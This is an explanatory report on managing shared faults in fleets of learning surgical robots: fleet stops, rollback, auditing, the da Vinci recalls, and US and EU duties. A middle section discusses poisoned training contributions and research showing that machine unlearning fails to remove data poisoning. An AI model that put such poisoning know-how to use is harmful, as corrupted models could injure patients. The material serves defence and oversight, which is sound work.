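Switching off a robot during an operation can harm the patient. The team may lose its view of the bleeding, and the instruments may be difficult to remove. According to a 2024 FDA recall record, a shutdown caused by a faulty power cord could prolong a procedure or force the team to convert to another method. In a petition, AJRC (2026) makes the disputed allegation that the da Vinci 5 intermittently loses power during surgery, and asks the FDA to request the most serious class of recall.

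Stopping a medical device even briefly can harm a patient. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA warns public about Johnson & Johnson heart pump controllers* describes a software error that restarts the controller and stops the pump for about 35 seconds. Johnson & Johnson linked the problem to two serious injuries and one death. Surgical robots don't usually keep a patient's blood moving, so the comparison is only an analogy, but the heart pump case is a good reason not to let a maker restart robots remotely while they are in use.

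FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) gives more careful instructions for the da Vinci 5 display fault described earlier, in which a surgeon could lose the view while the instruments stayed active. The surgeon can stop the instruments by lifting their head from the viewer. A colleague at the bedside then watches an external monitor while moving the instruments clear of tissue, and the team restarts the system only after that. The surgeon can press an emergency stop at any point to lock the arms.

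These instructions depend on a working external monitor. The fault in *FDA recall Z-1428-2026* (2026), the recall of 12 da Vinci 5 consoles discussed earlier, could remove interface content from that monitor. There is no evidence that any robot had both faults, but makers should check that a safe state doesn't rely on a part that might fail at the same time.

Locking the robot's arms only gives the team time to take over. To finish the operation manually, they need a surgeon who can do it without the robot, sterile instruments within reach, and an anaesthetist prepared for a longer procedure. With the stitching robot, the surgeon should also inspect the stitches already in place, since the faulty policy may have damaged the tissue. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, recommends agreed troubleshooting steps, timely conversion and practice in simulated emergencies.

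Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a chest operation in which the robot had an error that the team couldn't clear. The surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of converting to a non-robotic technique. The procedure became very long, and the patient lost the carbon dioxide holding the surgical space open and was then injured. The researchers also point to inadequate training and troubleshooting, so the surgeon's decision wasn't the only cause. A time limit agreed beforehand would make it easier for the team to stop trying to fix the robot.

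### The cost of stopping the whole fleet

If the maker stops all 1,000 robots in the illustrative fleet, hospitals lose 2,000 robotic operations a day. The stop is itself a correlated failure, with the maker's decision as the common cause. A hospital can't send its patients to a neighbour whose robots are also out of service, and many hospitals will need manual instruments, experienced surgeons and extra beds at the same time. A five-day stop would create a backlog of 10,000 operations, which would take 50 days to clear if the fleet could then perform 10% more operations a day than usual.

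A full stop is worthwhile only if delaying operations or doing them by another method would harm fewer patients than the fault. In a fleet that performs about 2,000 operations a day, a fault that causes one additional serious event per 2,000 operations would cause about one a day. If delays and other methods cause one per 1,000, a full stop would cause two a day and do more harm than the fault. If the fault instead harms one patient in 20, it would injure about 100 people a day, and the maker should stop the fleet at once.

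Narrower stops are often possible. The table is based on the same assumptions as the earlier inventory: 800 robots run the current policy, and one operation in 50 involves irradiated tissue. All the figures are illustrative.

| Response | Robotic operations lost a day | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every robot | 2,000 | An intruder may control the fleet, or a severe fault has no known cause |
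| Stop the current version | 1,600 | The fault appears only on that version |
| Stop using the current version on irradiated tissue | 32 | The fault affects only those patients |
| Switch off the learned function | 0 | The surgeon can do the same task by hand controls, and the rest of the robot is sound |

Stopping one function is usually best if the robot was designed to allow it, but this fails if the learned model affects other functions that staff haven't thought of. Stopping one version fails if older versions learned from the same bad data. A maker that doesn't know the cause of a serious fault may need to stop all its robots for a few hours, then return them to service as it rules out causes.

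Manufacturers already limit stops in similar ways. According to the FDA record, hospitals are advised not to start new operations on a da Vinci 5 that has shown the display fault, but they don't have to stop using all 47 affected systems. In a heart-pump recall, Johnson & Johnson's customers had to wait for further security fixes before reconnecting controllers to the network, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall for Johnson & Johnson devices due to cybersecurity risk*. To avoid interrupting care, hospitals could keep using some heart-pump controllers while waiting for service to update their hardware or software (*FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026)).

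An alarm shouldn't stop the fleet automatically. At the 2% monthly false-alarm rate in the 50-hospital example, automatic stops would shut down a sound fleet about once every four years. The alarm could instead pause the release while an engineer and a surgeon examine the cases.

### Why rollback doesn't clean the training process

After a rollback restores the old model on every robot, the server that trains the next version may still hold the bad contribution, and the model it is training may already have learned from it. If the maker continues training from that model, the same fault can return in the next update.

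Subtracting the bad change later may not work either. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the correct value of one number is 0, and one hospital's corrupted contribution moves the average to 5. The maker removes that hospital, and in the next round the other nine each send a change of −2 to correct the error, which brings the number to 3. If the maker then subtracts the original 5, the number overshoots to −2. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) identifies this intertwining of contributions over repeated rounds as the main obstacle to removing one participant.

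The most reliable solution is to retrain from scratch without the bad data, but this can be slow and expensive. "Machine unlearning" methods are cheaper and try to remove the influence of chosen data from an existing model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every corrupted sample, which most makers would not have, yet none could undo all the types of corruption. The researchers concluded that the methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

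The results of unlearning depend on the type and amount of bad data. *MUBox* (2025) found large differences between attacks. It also found that one method preserved a model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that even when the data is not corrupted, a model that has unlearned some of it can remain distinguishable from one that never saw that data.

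Retraining can also fail if the maker misses some of the bad data, because the remaining samples can put the harmful behaviour back into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). The paper's unlearning method, designed for cases where only some of the bad data is known, reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. It may be useful while investigators are still looking for the rest of the bad data, but it hasn't been shown to work on a robot policy.

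A maker can shorten retraining by saving copies of the shared model during training. If it saves one every ten rounds and a bad contribution enters in round 34 of 50, it can return to round 30 and repeat only 20 rounds. If the hospital's data was bad from the start, the maker has to begin again. The server can also store every hospital's changes from every round and use them later to remove one hospital's influence without full retraining, as *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes. For 40 hospitals, 50 rounds and a 6-gigabyte model (illustrative figures), this would take about 12 terabytes. Storing individual changes would also conflict with secure aggregation, which hides them from the server.

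Someone then has to check that the removal worked. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) finds no agreement on who should do this or what they should measure. For the stitching robot, the hospital that found the fault could supply the cases that revealed it, while other hospitals could check that the repaired model hasn't lost their own safety corrections. The repaired model then goes through testing and staged release like any other update.

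Robots on the restored version can return to service sooner, and their results further test the diagnosis. In the example of 50 hospitals, complications should fall from about 40 a month to about 20. If they stay near 40, the update probably wasn't the cause, and investigators should look at whatever else the hospitals share, such as a brand of thread.

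## Auditing the shared system and assigning responsibility

Investigators can trace a shared fault only if the maker and the hospitals kept the right records before it appeared. An audit checks those records in advance. There appears to be no published audit of a learned update to a surgical robot, so the evidence here comes from two da Vinci robot recalls involving ordinary parts and software. The legal duties are more directly relevant than these recalls because a robot policy is part of the medical device.

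### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

An auditor should be able to pick any operation and find out which version of the robot policy was running, what data trained it, which tests it passed and who approved it. This helps to explain an injury. The auditor should also be able to trace one hospital's contribution to every version trained on it and every robot that received those versions, so that the maker knows which hospitals to warn.

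Auditing the shared system requires information from both the maker and the hospitals, because the maker knows how it trained and released the model, while the hospital knows which patient had the operation and what happened afterwards. With federated learning, the recordings stay at the hospitals, so the maker's record can only refer to them, and an auditor can't examine them if a hospital deletes its copy. If secure aggregation hides the individual contributions, an auditor can establish that a hospital took part in a round of training but not what it sent.

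The table shows a record for a corrected version of the stitching robot's policy. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Record for stitching policy 8 | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hash of the model file; replaces policy 6, after the maker withdrew policy 7 | Recalculate the hash on several robots |
| Training data | 12,000 stitches from 38 hospitals, including 900 on irradiated tissue; training restarted from policy 6 | Ask two hospitals to produce the recordings they used |
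| Exclusions | 300 stitches from a hospital whose force sensor read 10% low | Search the training files for them |
| Tests | 7 failures in 100 stitches on irradiated practice tissue (limit: 10) | Repeat some of the tests |
| Versions tried | Three; the first two failed on irradiated tissue | Compare with the training server's log |
| Approval | Names of an engineer and a surgeon, the results each of them saw, and the FDA clearance that covers the change | Interview both |
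| Release | 2 hospitals on 2 March, 10 on 17 March and 27 on 1 April; one refused | Compare the server's log with the version each robot reports |
| Rollback | Five of the maker's robots returned to policy 6 on 1 March, in 9 to 14 minutes, and passed a stitching test | Watch a hospital do it |

The auditor has to inspect the robots as well as the records. The server's log shows what the maker sent, but a robot that was switched off that night may still be running the old version. A saved copy of policy 6 doesn't prove that rollback works, because the robot's other software may have changed since policy 6 last ran.

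Each operation needs a short record too. It should give the policy version, whether the learned function was on, the versions of the robot's other software, the date of the robot's last calibration and any force limit the surgeon set. The maker should send hospitals a copy of the audit record when it releases the update, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed after an accident.

### The arm test that didn't report failures

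In November 2025, Intuitive told some hospitals to stop using certain da Vinci robots immediately. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) traces the problem to 2022, when the company acted on failures of ball screws, which help move an instrument in and out along the robot's arm. A bent or misaligned screw can eventually break from fatigue. Intuitive introduced a field test to find these screws, but because of a software error the test didn't show technicians whether an arm had passed or failed. Arms that failed the test stayed in use, possibly for up to three years.

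The FDA lists 219 individual robot arms in 30 US states and 16 other countries and territories, and gives the cause as "process control". The record pairs each arm's serial number with its robot's. The arms come from about 120 robots, most of them the Xi model.

More than a dozen of those robots have all four arms on the list, far more than chance would produce. Intuitive has more than 11,000 da Vinci systems in use, most with four arms, so roughly one arm in 200 is affected. If the arms failed independently, only about one robot in 1.6 billion would have four failing arms. The public record doesn't explain the pattern. Arms on the same robot often have similar serial numbers, so they may come from the same production batch, and they have probably done the same operations. Intuitive may also have listed every arm on some robots as a precaution.

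One software error weakened the check at many hospitals because their technicians relied on the same test. That makes the case relevant here, although it involved neither a learned update nor a network attack. A shared check should itself be tested, from the measurement to the person who acts on it. Here the test apparently could identify a bad arm, but the result didn't reach the technician. Giving a technician an arm with a known bent screw and seeing whether they rejected it would probably have exposed the error.

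The number of rejections can also show that a check is broken. If, for example, 1% of arms have damaged screws, a working check should reject about ten in 1,000. The chance of it rejecting none is about one in 23,000, so a long run without rejections would suggest that the check is broken.

The maker of the stitching robot could try similar exercises:

- Submit a model that is known to pull too hard on irradiated tissue, and see whether the release system blocks it.
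- Add invented complications to a copy of the monitoring data, and see whether the alarm goes off and someone responds.
- Command a pull above the force limit on practice tissue, and measure the force with a separate gauge.

The maker should repeat these exercises whenever it changes the checks. It should run them on systems that can't send anything to a hospital, or the deliberately bad model could end up in use.

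### The 47 displays with outdated firmware

The display recall described earlier, in which a surgeon could lose the view while the instruments stayed active, shows why version records have to cover individual parts. The FDA lists the cause as "process change control". Intuitive's engineers had to visit hospitals to upgrade the firmware. Neither this recall nor the recall of 12 consoles running P1.2.1 involved a learned update.

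Of the 47 affected robots, 43 have serial numbers scattered through a run of 145 consecutive numbers, and the other four have later numbers. If Intuitive had known only the first and last affected numbers, it might have had to inspect as many as 436 robots to find the 47. With a record of the firmware in each display, Intuitive could identify the affected robots directly.

A version number for the whole robot may not reveal such a fault, since a robot with current control software can still contain an old display. The same problem could affect learned updates. A policy trained on images processed by one version of a camera's firmware might classify tissue differently on a robot with another version, and an audit record that listed only the policy would not show the firmware mismatch.

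### Duties after release in the United States

The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies to makers that seek FDA permission to sell a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. It must also make updates available on a regular cycle that it can justify for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

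The list of components must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but the law doesn't mention training data. The list could therefore help a maker find every robot with a vulnerable networking component, but not every robot whose policy learned from bad recordings. To find those robots, the maker would need the audit record.

Federal adverse event regulations also require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again. Makers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. They don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, so they may never report that a surgeon took over from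 a robot unless a contract requires it.

A maker that repairs or removes devices to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. Makers usually begin recalls themselves, and the FDA classifies them afterwards. The FDA posted the arm recall 87 days after Intuitive began it, and the display recall after 44 days. Intuitive had already notified the affected hospitals, but anyone relying on the public database would not have learned of the problems until the FDA posted the recalls.

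The FDA's February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, describes its contents as recommendations, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) calls them non-binding. They include security testing, access controls and designing devices so that makers can update them promptly, but no specific technical measure is mandatory, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The February version mainly aligned the guidance with the FDA's quality-management regulation, which is binding and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485.

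Makers still have reason to follow the guidance. Exponent (2026) reports that the FDA's new inspection manual, in effect since 2 February, has a section on cybersecurity. A maker that ignores the guidance may therefore have to justify its own approach to an inspector. The limits in an authorised PCCP are binding, unlike the recommendations in the September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots.

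### Duties after release in the European Union

EU device law is binding and sets shorter deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), since amended, requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within 2 days.

Several of the regulation's other duties suit a fleet better than the duty to report single events does. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could make the device's risks unacceptable. For higher-risk devices, they must write a safety report at least once a year that includes sales volumes, the estimated number of patients and, where practicable, how often hospitals use the device. The usage figures could supply the count of operations missing from the FDA's public reports.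 When a cluster of serious incidents involves the same type of device in more than one country, the national authorities must coordinate their assessments.

The regulation also bars a maker investigating an incident from altering the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. A rollback to protect patients might not count as an investigation, but it could erase evidence of the cause, so the maker should copy the faulty model and its logs first.

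The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes many AI systems in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. These duties were due to reach medical devices in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028. A type of AI system on the market before that date will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. It isn't clear when retraining would count as a significant change. A maker could start selling a robot in July 2028 and retrain its policy every few months, arguing each time that the change was too small to end the exemption.

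Under the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals will also have to monitor how the AI works, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Some complications, such as the return of a cancer, can appear later than that, so hospitals should keep the logs of operations for longer. A hospital that has reason to think normal use of the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

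After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the maker immediately, which means within 24 hours under draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). For medical devices, the AI Act will require separate reports to the authorities only for infringements of fundamental rights. Injuries will still be reported under medical device law.

This arrangement may change before it takes effect. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, notes that medical technology must still meet parallel requirements under AI law and device law. The European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The wider revision of device law is not yet binding, and the European Parliament planned to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción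 Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Who should do what

The law fixes only part of the division of work. The table combines existing powers with a proposed allocation of the remaining tasks.

| Party | Main tasks | What it can stop or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Keep the audit record, test updates and shared checks, and warn every affected hospital | Can halt a release or withdraw a version from the whole fleet |
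| Hospital | Check calibration, test each new version locally, and record versions and outcomes | Can stop using a robot; can refuse an update if the contract and the robot's design allow it |
| Surgeon | Set limits for the patient, and report takeovers and suspected faults | Should be able to switch off the learned function or finish by hand at any time |
| Regulator | Review devices, inspect records and compare reports from different hospitals | Can refuse authorisation, and can order a recall in serious cases |

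Responsibility should follow knowledge and control. A surgeon can see that a stitch is too tight but can't know that the training data included few irradiated patients. If the maker knew about that gap and didn't disclose it, the surgeon shouldn't be blamed for the result merely because they had formal control of the robot. But a hospital that skipped the calibration check, or a surgeon who ignored a clear warning, would share the responsibility.

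Any of the four should be able to stop the part they control on reasonable suspicion, except during an operation, when only the team in the room can judge whether stopping is safe. Restarting should be harder and require evidence from the maker and agreement from the hospital.

### Central control or a local veto

The US cybersecurity law requires makers to offer updates but doesn't require hospitals to install them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, hospitals must suspend a dangerous system, but the article doesn't cover refusing a new version. A hospital's right to refuse an update will therefore depend largely on the contract, and the hospital should settle that right before buying the robot.

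Makers have a reasonable case for central control of updates. They have the training data, the test results and reports from the whole fleet, while a small hospital may have no one who can evaluate a learned model. Letting hospitals choose creates more versions to support. If hospitals can run any of five robot policies on any of four versions of the operating software, the maker must test 20 combinations before releasing each security fix. A hospital that refuses an update can also leave a dangerous flaw in place.

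The drawback of central control is that the maker's mistakes reach every hospital, including those that could have spotted them. At the cancer centre, for example, the faulty stitching update would raise failed stitches from about 0.7 to about 2.1 a week.

A veto helps in that case but would do harm if every hospital used it. At the other 39 hospitals, the same update cuts failures from about 19 a week to about 10. The totals for the fleet are:

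| Who installs the update | Failed stitches a week |
|---|---|
| No hospital | 20 |
| All 40 hospitals | 12 |
| All except the cancer centre | About 10.6 |

The best result comes from letting the cancer centre refuse the update while the others accept it. These figures are illustrative, and real hospitals would have to decide with much less information. Keeping a few hospitals on an older version also limits how far one bad update can spread, though the older version may have faults of its own.

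Hospitals should probably be able to veto changes to learned behaviour but not urgent security fixes, which is possible if the maker stores the two separately. A hospital that wants to delay a security fix should have to disconnect the robot until it installs the fix. A hospital that rejects a new robot policy should be able to keep the old version for a set period, such as 90 days, and then review the decision with the maker. It should give its reasons, and the maker should pass them on to the other hospitals, because one hospital's refusal may be the first warning of a shared fault.

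The maker should still be able to withdraw a version it knows is dangerous, even if a hospital wants to keep it. The robot should then finish any operation in progress and block new ones from starting with that version. A hospital that can't accept the replacement could switch off the learned function and use the rest of the robot.

### Whether any rule measures correlated risk

None of the US or EU rules described here explicitly requires a maker to measure the correlation between failures across its fleet. The multi-patient harm view in the FDA's cybersecurity guidance comes close, because makers use it to consider how one security problem could affect many patients. But the view is only recommended, and a mistake in training could harm just as many people without a security breach.

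The EU's binding rules on trends and clusters mainly help detect a shared fault after it has started to cause incidents. The European Commission must also have systems for finding patterns in the reports that could reveal new risks, but neither the rules nor these systems would identify a fleet with a shared fault that hasn't yet caused a failure.

Regulators could ask makers how many robots depend on each shared part, how many operations those robots perform and how quickly the maker can stop a faulty version. Requiring makers to state the correlation itself would be less practical, because shared failures are too rare to provide a good estimate. For the 900 robots on the update server in the earlier inventory, stopping a faulty version in one day instead of five would cut the number of exposed operations from 9,000 to 1,800. The maker could support its estimate of the stopping time with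 the results of a practice stop.

Makers might give nearly identical policies different names to make the exposure figure look lower. Splitting 900 robots into two groups of 450 would then appear to halve the exposure, even if both policies learned from the same recordings. An auditor would need to trace both policies back to their training data before counting them separately.
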